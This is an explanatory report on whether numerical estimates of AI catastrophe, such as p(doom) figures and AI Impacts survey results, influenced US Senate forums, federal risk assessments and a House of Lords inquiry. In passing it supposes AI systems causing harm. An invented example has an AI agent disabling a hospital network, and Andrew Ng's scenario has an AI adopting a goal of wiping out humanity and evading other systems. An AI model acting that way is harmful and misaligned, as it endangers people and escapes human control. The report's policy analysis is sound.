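# Do numerical estimates of AI risk change government decisions?

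## The numbers officials are given, and how to tell whether they changed a decision

Researchers, forecasters and companies produce numerical estimates of the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Some are probabilities, such as a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction. Others are expected amounts of harm, such as deaths per year. Legislators and regulators see them in surveys, hearings, private briefings and company reports. The people who produce the estimates often hope that governments will act on them.

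High estimates of AI risk have been public since at least 2011, when Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, put the chance of extinction soon after human-level AI arrives at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes his remark and a figure of about 20 percent that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has said 10 to 20 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* adds Elon Musk, at up to 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios observed that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear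 reactor.

Few laws followed. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In the US Congress, 11 AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious federal bills on frontier AI, none of which Congress had passed.

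To tell whether an estimate changed a decision, one has to know what kind of number officials received, what they did with it, and what other pressures they faced. Counting laws is not enough, because a legislature can pass a strict law for reasons unrelated to any risk estimate, or take an estimate seriously and still fail to agree on a bill.

### What p(doom) means

These extinction figures are informally called p(doom), the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The term began as shorthand in online discussions of AI risk and spread to the press in 2023.

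Two people who quote a p(doom) may be answering different questions. In 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built at 20 percent, and the chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up" its future in the same period at 46 percent. A journalist could fairly report either as his p(doom). The periods vary too. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the odds of extinction within the next decade were over 10 percent, while Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave his 50 percent estimate for "an undefined time period". Christiano and Legg both count from when somebody builds a sufficiently powerful system, so their figures leave out the chance that nobody does.

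*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says an extinction probability can inform a decision when its time horizon, endpoint, evidence and assumptions about how people deploy AI are clear. The *If Anyone Builds It* collection also objects that a high p(doom) can reflect either a belief that the world cannot prevent a catastrophe or a belief that it could but won't. A law would help only in the second case, and the figure alone does not distinguish the two.

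The figure also doesn't show how much its author knows. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die. Suppose you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might extrapolate and put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But any of the three unseen sides could also have a star, so the probability could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. CSET calls the lower value Belief and the upper one Plausibility, and attributes the gap to ignorance. It argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, so it recommends that policymakers who hear a probability also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

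### Five kinds of number

A risk estimate, in the strict sense, is a stated probability of a defined harm, or an expected amount of harm, over a stated period. Hubinger's figure qualifies, with extinction as the harm and a decade as the period. The two forms of the definition connect through a standard identity. If an event E causes a loss L, and there is no loss without E, then

E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E]

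In words, the expected loss equals the probability of the event times the average loss if it happens. A 10 percent chance of an event that kills all eight billion people alive corresponds to 800 million expected deaths. (How to count the people who would then never be born is a question of values that the identity cannot answer.)

Four other kinds of number circulate in the same debates, and it is easy to mistake them for risk estimates.

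A capability forecast gives the chance that AI will be able to do something by a certain date, not the chance that it will cause harm. By 2024, the combined forecast of more than 1,300 people on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, was a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that the question was about performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which is not quite what the name suggests. The paper accepts the 96 percent figure but says it means little for policy.

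A capability threshold describes a level of ability at which a company or a law requires extra safeguards, such as a model's ability to give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. The threshold may not contain a number, but people treat it as one because companies test for it with scored evaluations.

Compute thresholds classify AI models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models above 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), and California's law starts at 10^26. The tenfold difference affects how many models each law covers, but neither threshold is an estimate of the chance of disaster.

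A harm threshold is the amount of damage that counts as a catastrophe. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statute, which sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This gives the severity part of a risk estimate, but the legislature described the probability in words, as a "foreseeable and material risk", rather than as a number.

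Regulators can nonetheless use these numbers in place of risk estimates, which are harder to make reliably. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) orders three of the metrics from the least direct measure of harm to the most direct. Training compute is easy to measure but is a very imperfect proxy for risk. Capabilities are a better proxy but harder to test, and they also omit factors such as the number of malicious users and how well society has prepared. Ideally, regulators would measure risk itself, but estimates of it are still highly unreliable. The paper recommends using compute as an initial filter and capabilities as the main trigger for safeguards.

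They also describe how a risk estimate could be used to set a capability threshold. A regulator or company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm, estimates the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit, and writes that level into its rules. Anyone tracing the estimate's influence has to allow for the fact that the probability determined the threshold but doesn't appear in the finished rule. In 2024, however, Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds seemed to consider mostly whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and much less how likely that harm was.

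### Four levels of influence

Scholars who study how governments use research have never agreed on what "use" means. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) lists seven meanings, and more than thirty years later the National Academies' *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) still called the concept elusive. Part of the difficulty is that direct use may be less common than indirect use. Weiss argued in a 1977 article that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems".

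For a single number the possibilities are narrower, and four levels cover them:

1. Mention: an official repeats the number, or an official document includes it.
2. Agenda: the number helps to bring about a hearing, an inquiry or a bill that would otherwise not have happened, or not then.
3. Text of a rule: the number changes a duty, a threshold, a penalty or an exemption in a draft or a law.
4. Final decision: the number changes what the authority does in the end, for instance whether it passes the law or blocks the model.

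An estimate does not have to pass through these stages in order. A minister may act on a confidential estimate that no public document mentions, and a clause that an estimate shaped may never get out of committee.

Officials' mentions of an estimate are the easiest evidence to find and the weakest. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Using Research* lists "political uses" of research, in which decision-makers settle their position before they turn to the findings. Even research that shapes how officials understand a problem, a use called "conceptual", is often also used to persuade. In a study the foundation published, 73 percent of the observed conceptual uses involved an attempt to persuade other policymakers. A senator who quotes a 10 percent estimate of AI risk in a speech therefore probably expects it to persuade colleagues, and it may or may not have persuaded the senator.

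### Four tests

To claim more than a mention, one needs evidence on four points:

1. The number came before the decision.
2. The decision-maker gave it as a reason.
3. The decision would have differed had the number been ten times smaller.
4. No incident, interest or party motive explains the decision equally well.

Checking the timing rules out the most obvious errors, such as crediting a survey with a bill drafted a year before it. The second test is weaker than it looks, because politicians give the reasons they expect to persuade people and may cite a number that didn't affect their decision. It can also miss a number that did matter, if the official preferred to cite something else in public.

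The third test, whether a tenfold change in the estimate would have changed the decision, separates the influence of a number from the influence of a worry. The factor is ten because published estimates of AI risk differ by much more than that. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that AI as Normal Technology discusses, a high estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times a low one among superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. An official who would do the same thing at 10 percent and at 1 percent doesn't need estimates precise enough to tell these groups apart. AI as Normal Technology suggests that this is the usual case, and that experts turn vague fears into pseudo-precise numbers which policymakers turn back into vague fears. Its example is Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission described her p(doom) of 15 percent as the view of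 a techno-optimist.

Officials may have reasoned well even when the third test fails. If the 10 percent in the calculation above is cut to 1 percent, the expected deaths fall from 800 million to 80 million, which is still more than enough to justify an expensive law. The *If Anyone Builds It* collection similarly argues that a 5 percent chance of killing everyone already goes far beyond what would justify shutting down the whole field. A legislator who agreed might coherently vote the same way at 1 percent. That legislator would be acting on the belief that the risk is well above negligible, which many different estimates would support. The particular figure still would have made no difference, even though people put great effort into refining it through surveys and forecasting tournaments.

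Nobody can run the third test directly, because the decision happened only once. The evidence has to come from the wording of the rule, its successive drafts, or experiments in which researchers show different numbers to different officials. The fourth test requires looking for other explanations, such as an accident in the same month, a company that stands to gain from the rule, or an election. There have usually been plenty of these in AI policy, and a number that reaches officials around the time of an accident will often fail the test even if it contributed to the decision.

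### An invented bill

Suppose a senator introduces a bill on frontier models in March. Its preamble cites a survey in which researchers gave AI, on average, a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction within a century. The bill requires any developer who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework (its rules for testing models and responding to the results), report serious incidents within 15 days, and hire an outside auditor once a year. The senator read the survey in January and quotes the 10 percent figure in every interview.

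The bill passes the first two tests. But if the 10 in its preamble were changed to a 1, every duty in the bill would stay the same, as would the developers it covers, the 15-day period and the yearly audit, so the number did not shape the text.

The survey may still have put the issue on the agenda, but we can't tell from the bill alone. If the senator had introduced nearly the same bill two years earlier, before the survey existed, then the survey was cited but didn't put the issue on the agenda. The case for an agenda effect is much stronger if office records show that staff had dropped AI from the year's plans and restored it the week after the survey came out. It is weaker if an AI agent also disabled a hospital network that week.

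Under a second bill, the regulator must block a model's release if an independent panel estimates a greater than 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will contribute to more than 1,000 deaths in the following year. The panel reports 1 in 500, and the regulator blocks the release. Had the panel reported 1 in 5,000, the model would have gone on sale. The third test gives a clear answer here because the rule makes the decision depend on the probability.

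### Advice that stays private

Real cases are harder to judge than invented ones because much of the relevant conversation is private. In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, led a series of closed-door forums on AI (Axios, 2023). He opened the one on "doomsday scenarios" by asking all the participants for their p(doom), according to unnamed people in the room quoted in Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). One of them called it "kind of surreal" and said that the answers were all over the place, or that people declined to answer. Schumer confirmed that the subject came up but would not give his own figure. He said some participants were less alarmed about catastrophic risks than he had expected, so the exchange may even have lowered his concern, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

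A high estimate of AI risk could make officials less likely to act, and this effect would be especially hard to detect. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously, said people who bring "extreme predictions" usually undermine their own credibility. If other members react the same way and decline to act, the public record would contain only an absence of bills.

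The influence of company assessments is also hard to trace. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, by default every three months. The law exempts these reports from the state's public records act, so an official could read a probability in one and act on it without any journalist or researcher being able to connect the two. Anyone can search a published rule for a probability, but what persuaded the people who voted for it may stay unknown unless they release their drafts and correspondence.

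## Researcher surveys in the US Senate, 2023–2024

The influence of researcher surveys on government is easier to trace than that of private advice, because anyone can read the questions and answers. The best-known surveys on AI risk come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, whose lead researcher, Katja Grace, has run four since 2016. The 2022 results were already public when Chuck Schumer and three other senators were working out what the US Senate should do about AI, and the 2023 results came out during that work.

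### What AI Impacts asked

In 2022 AI Impacts sent survey invitations to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) reports 738 respondents. In 2023 the group invited every researcher from those conferences and four other leading venues whose email address it could find. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15 percent.

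AI Impacts gave each respondent one of several versions of the extinction question at random. In the basic version, respondents estimated how likely it was that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. Another version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 AI Impacts added a third, which was the basic version with "within the next 100 years" at the end.

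Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question about the long-run effects on humanity if machines eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100 percent probability among outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Outcome | 2022: median, mean (answers) | 2023: median, mean (answers) |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5%, 15.7% (149) | 5%, 16.2% (1,321) |
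| Inability to control AI causes it | 10%, 20.5% (162) | 10%, 19.4% (661) |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | 5%, 14.4% (655) |
| Long-run effect is "extremely bad", assuming machines outdo workers at every task | 5%, 14% (559) | 5%, 9% (2,704) |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. A journalist could accurately report 5, 9, 16 or 19 percent from the 2023 survey.

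The median in the second row was twice the median in the first in both years, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so can't be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but naming a mechanism seems to have doubled the typical answer. The hundred-year limit should lower the estimate, but the median stayed at 5 percent.

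A factor of two is small compared with the disagreement among experts. But Grace and colleagues also discuss a study by Karger and colleagues in which changing the form of the question moved college graduates' estimates by nearly six orders of magnitude. The lower answers came from people who had first seen examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace doubts that her respondents made this kind of error. She argues that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001 percent would naturally enter 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5. She also notes that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of the other respondents.

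### "Half of researchers give a 10 percent chance"

The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction comes from two 2022 survey results. On the broad question, 48 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. On the question about losing control of AI, the median was 10 percent, so at least half gave that figure or higher.

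Neither result quite supports the claim. The 48 percent answered on the assumption that machines will outperform human workers at everything, and the question included extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. The other result is based on answers from 162 people. The median answer to the basic question that year was 5 percent.

The claim fits the larger 2023 survey less well. The share of respondents giving at least 10 percent fell to 38 percent on the broad question and ranged from 41.2 to 51.4 percent on the three extinction questions. The 51.4 percent must belong to the question about losing control, the only one with a median of 10. In a post that DailyAI reproduced, AI Impacts summarised the results as "About a third to a half give over 10%", which puts half at the top of the range.

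"Extinction" is also too narrow a word for what the respondents were estimating. Grace says it isn't clear how much of the probability they put on everyone dying and how much on permanent disempowerment or other disasters, and that some written comments suggest the share for literal extinction is low. An accurate claim would be that between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers who answered gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or something comparably bad.

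These figures are now three years old. Grace ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 she still described its results as "coming soon". A journal has since published the 2023 paper, using the same October 2023 answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a study of an audience at Harvard, still used the 2023 figures as its benchmark in March 2026.

### Objections to the survey

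Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines will outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, partly because the survey didn't specify how extinction would come about.

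The complaint about assumptions applies to the broad question but not to the three direct ones. Respondents didn't have to assume such machines to answer those, and their mean answers were higher. Grace replies to the other complaints that people had often said nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and the survey showed this was false. She adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. She also argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to rush a technology or to regulate it already depends on a guess about the future.

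She largely agrees with Dietterich about careful analysis. She calls the forecasts "rough estimates" and thinks a dedicated study of the risks would often be a better response than "acting on the exact numbers". So although she runs the survey, she isn't asking legislators to treat 5 percent differently from 4 or 8 percent.

The other common objection is that worried researchers were more likely to answer. Self-selection can distort such results. The people who came to the Harvard event gave a median of about 50 percent before it began, ten times the researchers' figure, and the study attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend.

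AI Impacts replies that its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people could have left because the questions on extinction annoyed them. Grace calculated that the median would still be 5 percent in the most pessimistic case, where the least worried 5 percent dropped out and the least worried 5 percent of the remainder skipped the question. She also found a median of 5 percent among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

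That last check is the most persuasive because it removes the people with a cause to promote. It still can't show how the 85 percent who never responded would have answered. Dietterich, for example, stayed out because of his opinions. Grace accepts that some bias may remain and suggests paying a sample of researchers much more than the usual $50 to see whether their answers differ.

A legislator who hears only the median, even a perfectly representative one, wouldn't know that researchers are divided. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, found that opinions clustered around two views of AI, as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts also knew the least about concepts from AI safety research. Field recruited some of the safety researchers through a fellowship on the subject, so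 the sizes of the two groups are weak evidence of how common each view is.

### Schumer's question

On 6 December 2023, Schumer asked seventeen researchers, executives and policy analysts at a closed forum for their p(doom) and "p(hope)", allowing each participant thirty seconds or less to give both. The probabilities concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of mental work. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) gives the fullest account of the exchange.

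Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the control of advanced AI, gave a figure in the double digits. He told Miller that he didn't find it useful to be more exact, because the odds of a coin flip (50 percent), two heads in a row (25 percent) and Russian roulette (about 17 percent) were all "unacceptably high", so on his view a threefold difference in the estimate shouldn't affect what the Senate does.

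Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejected the question, saying the threat is "not a probability, it's a decision problem" because the outcome, unlike the weather, depends on what people decide. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, declined to put a number on the danger and compared it to other hypothetical and unproven risks, such as a particle accelerator creating a black hole.

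Some participants said zero, and according to Russell they were almost exactly the ones with a financial interest in AI. Nobody has published the full list of answers, so his observation can't be checked, but it would have given a senator a reason to discount the low estimates. Others discussed whether companies were exaggerating the danger to bring in rules that would hold back competitors, which would have been a reason to discount the high estimates. Miller reports that those present quickly rejected this theory.

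The official record of the meeting leaves the exchange out. In his prepared remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer called for a discussion of the risks in "concrete and sober terms" and didn't mention p(doom). At the end he listed four points of agreement, which *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) preserves:

- AI can do both great good and great harm.
- Competition among open-source developers could help safety if the leading companies cooperate.
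- The government must enforce guardrails against a race to the bottom.
- Research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is key to reducing existential risk.

A person could have agreed with all four whether they believed the risk was 1 percent or 50 percent.

### The written statements

*Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, lists written statements from fifteen of the seventeen participants. These statements are more informative than thirty-second answers. The participant who offered the senators a calculation was a sceptic.

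Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an investment firm called AI Fund, wrote that he saw no plausible path from AI to human extinction. To show how one might estimate the risk anyway, he broke a single scenario into three steps in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*. A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 1 in 1,000), other AI systems fail to notice or stop it (less than 1 in 100), and it gains the means to kill everyone (less than 1 in 100). Multiplying these gives

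1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

over the next hundred years. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave a probability 500,000 times as high for extinction or disempowerment over the same period.

Ng described the calculation as hypothetical and some of its assumptions as debatable. The result is very sensitive to those assumptions: if each step were ten times as likely, the product would be 1 in 10,000, a thousand times higher. The multiplication is also valid only if each probability is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. An AI system that had already evaded every other system would presumably be unusually capable, which would make the third step more likely than it looks in isolation. The product also covers only one scenario, and the total risk would have to include the others.

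The three most worried participants gave no percentages in their statements. *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023) calls human extinction the "most likely outcome" if developers build smarter-than-human AI before they know how to align it. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) refers to "an unacceptable risk". Yoshua Bengio gave a public estimate of about 20 percent that year, but *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) omits it and describes catastrophe as "a distinct possibility, not a remote one".

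The omission makes sense given their proposals. Russell and Bengio both wanted developers to prove that a system is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must. Under such a rule, the developer has to supply the evidence, so the government doesn't need its own estimate of the danger. Ng, who thought the risk was "vanishingly small", wanted Congress to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy, and to require them to "quantify the chance" of each scenario. He expected careful estimates to show which fears were unrealistic. He saw little value in "taking the average of people's opinions", which is roughly what a survey does.

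Others asked for measurements. *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus* (2023) urged senators to keep asking how much AI adds to the risk from biological weapons. People testing the models had told Titus that chatbots could give an attacker useful information, but he knew of no comparison with what the attacker could find on the internet. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar pointed out that policymakers can't know which experts are right about AGI, and proposed an institute that would agree on a definition of AGI, develop tests for it, and raise the alarm if anyone built it.

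### The 2024 roadmap

In May 2024 Schumer and his three colleagues, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, published a roadmap for AI legislation as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. It drew on all nine forums and more than 150 experts. Most of it concerns research funding, jobs, elections, copyright and defence. Its recommendations contain no probability of catastrophe, though in one of them the senators ask for something close to one.

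The passage is in the chapter on national security. The senators acknowledge that there is great uncertainty about AGI and no agreed definition of it. They encourage "the relevant committees" to define AGI with the help of experts, to "characterize both the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks", and to develop a policy framework "based on that analysis".

This is a sensible order of work, and it resembles calculating an expected loss. But the likelihood here is that of AGI being developed, which is a capability forecast. A committee could put it at 90 percent and still believe that the chance of disaster is tiny. The committee's conclusion would then depend on the "magnitude of the risks", and the senators don't say whether that means how bad a disaster would be, how probable it is once AGI exists, or both.

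They also didn't name a committee, set a date, provide any money or direct an agency to do the work. They only encouraged committees to do the analysis, and committees were free to ignore them. There is no public sign that any committee did it, although one could have done so in private.

In the chapter on AI risks, the senators report that experts had proposed several ways to decide which systems to regulate, including the amount of computation, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and how people use the system. The senators prefer a regime "that focuses on the capabilities of AI systems", with regular updates as research advances. They want committees to look for proxies for capabilities that tests can't yet measure directly, and to work out which circumstances would justify compulsory testing before release.

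Koessler and colleagues recommended much the same in 2024. Congress could pass a law based on capabilities before anyone completes the analysis of AGI. It would need to know what a model can do and which abilities are dangerous. A probability estimate could still help decide how strict the threshold should be, but the roadmap doesn't mention this use.

### What the estimates could have changed

AI Impacts published its 2023 results in January 2024, a month after the forum, so only the older, smaller survey could have prompted Schumer's question. The p(doom) answers can't have put the subject on the Senate's agenda, because Schumer had included "doomsday scenarios" among the forum topics six months earlier, when he announced his plans for AI in June 2023.

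The 2022 AI Impacts survey came early enough to have drawn senators' attention to AI risk. But when Schumer explained in December 2023 why the subject needed a meeting, he cited the open letter in which scientists and executives had called for a six-month pause in AI development. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 or GPT-4 the following spring could also have drawn senators' attention without a survey. The statements by Ng, Bengio, Russell, Bourgon, Omaar and Titus don't cite AI Impacts either.

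The roadmap would probably read the same if the estimates had been ten times smaller, because neither its preference for capability-based rules nor its request for more analysis depends on a particular level of risk. If the p(doom) exchange affected the roadmap, it was through the disagreement among the answers. Senators had heard answers from zero to double digits, along with refusals to answer, which gave them good reason to ask committees to find out the likelihood for themselves. They give a similar reason in the roadmap, citing uncertainty and the lack of a shared definition. But they could have learned about both from the written statements, and defining AGI with experts was part of Omaar's proposal, which included no estimate.

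The roadmap does contain one figure that came from outside experts and clearly shaped its text. The senators recommend spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence, the level the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed in its final report. The commission's proposal explains the amount, but it may not explain why the senators wanted to spend more, since everyone at the forum on innovation supported spending at that level and many of them stood to benefit. If the commission had proposed $3.2 billion, the senators would very likely have recommended less.

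## Official risk assessments in the United States and Britain

Federal law already required a study of AI risk similar to the one the four senators encouraged committees to undertake in May 2024, on the likelihood of AGI and the size of its risks. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess the risk of human extinction, and of lesser worldwide catastrophes, over the next 30 years. The department's first assessment, published in autumn 2024, includes annual odds for a supervolcano eruption but no probability of its own for an AI catastrophe.

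### What Congress ordered

The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. Its examples are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and "emerging technologies", which the department took to mean AI.

As codified in the U.S. Code, the Act requires the report to Congress to include:

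- expert estimates of the total risk over 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences;
- the same for each of the most worrying threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible";
- a forecast, in both words and numbers, of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over ten years.

Only the second item lets the department leave out an estimate it considers unworkable. Read literally, the Act requires a figure for the total risk, however rough.

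The bill first introduced in the U.S. Congress assigned the risk assessment to the President, with help from an interagency committee. The final Act assigned it to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), with the first report due by December 2023 and a new one every ten years. They commissioned the work from a federally funded research centre run by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024) dates the report's publication to about the end of October 2024, ten months late.

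### Why RAND did not focus on probabilities

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published research on six threats. Willis and colleagues expected some readers to look for probabilities, so they explained in one section why these were not the main product.

Their first reason is a lack of evidence. AI is entirely new, supervolcanoes last erupted in the distant past, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. Structured surveys of experts can sometimes fill such gaps, but Willis and colleagues thought surveys would probably not be enough for very new or poorly understood risks. They would have low confidence in a probability from any source for these risks "for the foreseeable future".

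The other reason is that analysts often use expected losses to rank different dangers on one scale. A single scale would be more misleading than useful for these six threats, because they arise from very different processes and are supported by very different kinds of evidence. For example, a table would not distinguish a 1 percent estimate based on rock deposits from one based on a questionnaire.

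They asked how each threat could unfold, what harm it would do, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence is, but they didn't rank the threats. This approach identifies which steps in a chain of events are well understood and where someone could intervene. It doesn't show an official with a fixed budget which of two threats deserves more money.

Willis and colleagues made an exception for the two natural hazards. Geologists have identified at least 47 supereruptions, and astronomers can combine the record of past impacts with observations of nearby asteroids and comets. The table below lists the assessment's frequencies, and the last column converts them to the Act's 30-year period using 1 − (1 − p)^30, where p is the chance in any one year.

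| Event | Estimated frequency | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 30 m across, devastates a city-sized area | once in 100 years | 26% |
| Asteroid about 300 m across, devastates a country-sized area | once in 100,000 years | 0.03% |
| Asteroid about 3,000 m across, global devastation | once in 10 million years | 0.0003% |
| Supervolcano eruption | once in 15,000 years | 0.2% |

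Volcanoes got a probability and AI did not, even though RAND's search of its main database for papers on catastrophic risks returned 88 for AI and only 16 for supervolcanoes. But volcanoes have a record of past events from which to calculate a rate.

Willis and colleagues describe the likelihood of a catastrophe from AI as "deeply uncertain", a technical term meaning that analysts don't know, or can't agree on, which model fits the problem, what probabilities to put into it or how to value the outcomes. Willis and colleagues expect AI mainly to make other dangers worse. For example, a faulty decision-support system might give a leader a false warning of incoming enemy missiles, or someone might use drug-discovery software to design a chemical weapon.

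They found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take over and disempower humanity within 30 years, and called the likelihood over a century unknowable. They reported survey results, including the median of 5 percent from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, only as a record of researchers' opinions.

An official could easily take "no compelling evidence" to mean "very unlikely". Willis and colleagues warn in a footnote that low confidence is not a proxy for low probability, but their wording doesn't always distinguish the two. They write that there is inadequate evidence that AI would lead to a global catastrophe in the period they studied. A few pages later, they say AI is about as likely to be used in ways that cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans are to cause one, "which seems high as it is". A table lists the risk from AI as increasing over the next decade, but the text says uncertainties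 make the change hard to determine. An official could find support in their assessment for a risk closer to 0.01 percent or one closer to 5 percent.

They also did not provide the total that Congress had asked for. They found that overall risk "has been increasing in recent years" and will probably keep increasing.

### What the government did with the assessment

RAND's recommendations depended largely on the quality of the evidence. Where the evidence is good and the damage would be limited, as with small asteroids, Willis and colleagues advise governments to write plans using existing procedures. For AI, they recommend research, international talks, and exercises that test policies against many possible futures. Because there is no reliable probability for AI risk, they advise studying it further rather than planning for it in the usual way.

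The Act also requires action after the report. The department and FEMA must add an annex to each federal emergency plan that explains how the government would meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe. FEMA must then test the strategy in an exercise, and the department must send Congress recommendations. But this part of the U.S. Code sets no date for the annexes, and the exercise is not due until a year after they are completed. It also gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and produce the assessments and reports.

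A probability estimate would have made little difference to the annexes, because Congress told the planners to assume that several levels of critical infrastructure are down, that state and local governments are largely out of action, and that the military is too busy to help. The planners had to make those assumptions whether the chance of an AI catastrophe was 5 percent or 0.5 percent.

The department doesn't appear to have published any annexes or announced an exercise. On the fourth day of his second term, in January 2025, President Trump called for FEMA's dissolution in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). The political change explains a lack of follow-up at least as well as any weakness in the assessment.

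RAND later surveyed experts about remedies for AI catastrophe. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US specialists in early 2025 to judge 11 types of legal and policy measure. The panel favoured voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, and rated mandatory audits among the least promising measures. It also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. These judgements could help a legislator choose between bills even without agreement on how probable a catastrophe is.

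### Britain's worded likelihoods

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took a firmer position in *Large language models and generative AI*, published in February 2024. The committee concluded that existential risks were "almost certain" not to materialise within three years and "highly likely" not to within a decade. It considered an AI catastrophe with thousands of deaths in the UK unlikely within three years, but could not rule one out.

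The committee therefore concluded that fears of extinction were exaggerated and should not distract the government from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, or from the technology's benefits. In this case, a judgement of likelihood does seem to have shaped official advice, and it supported giving extinction less attention.

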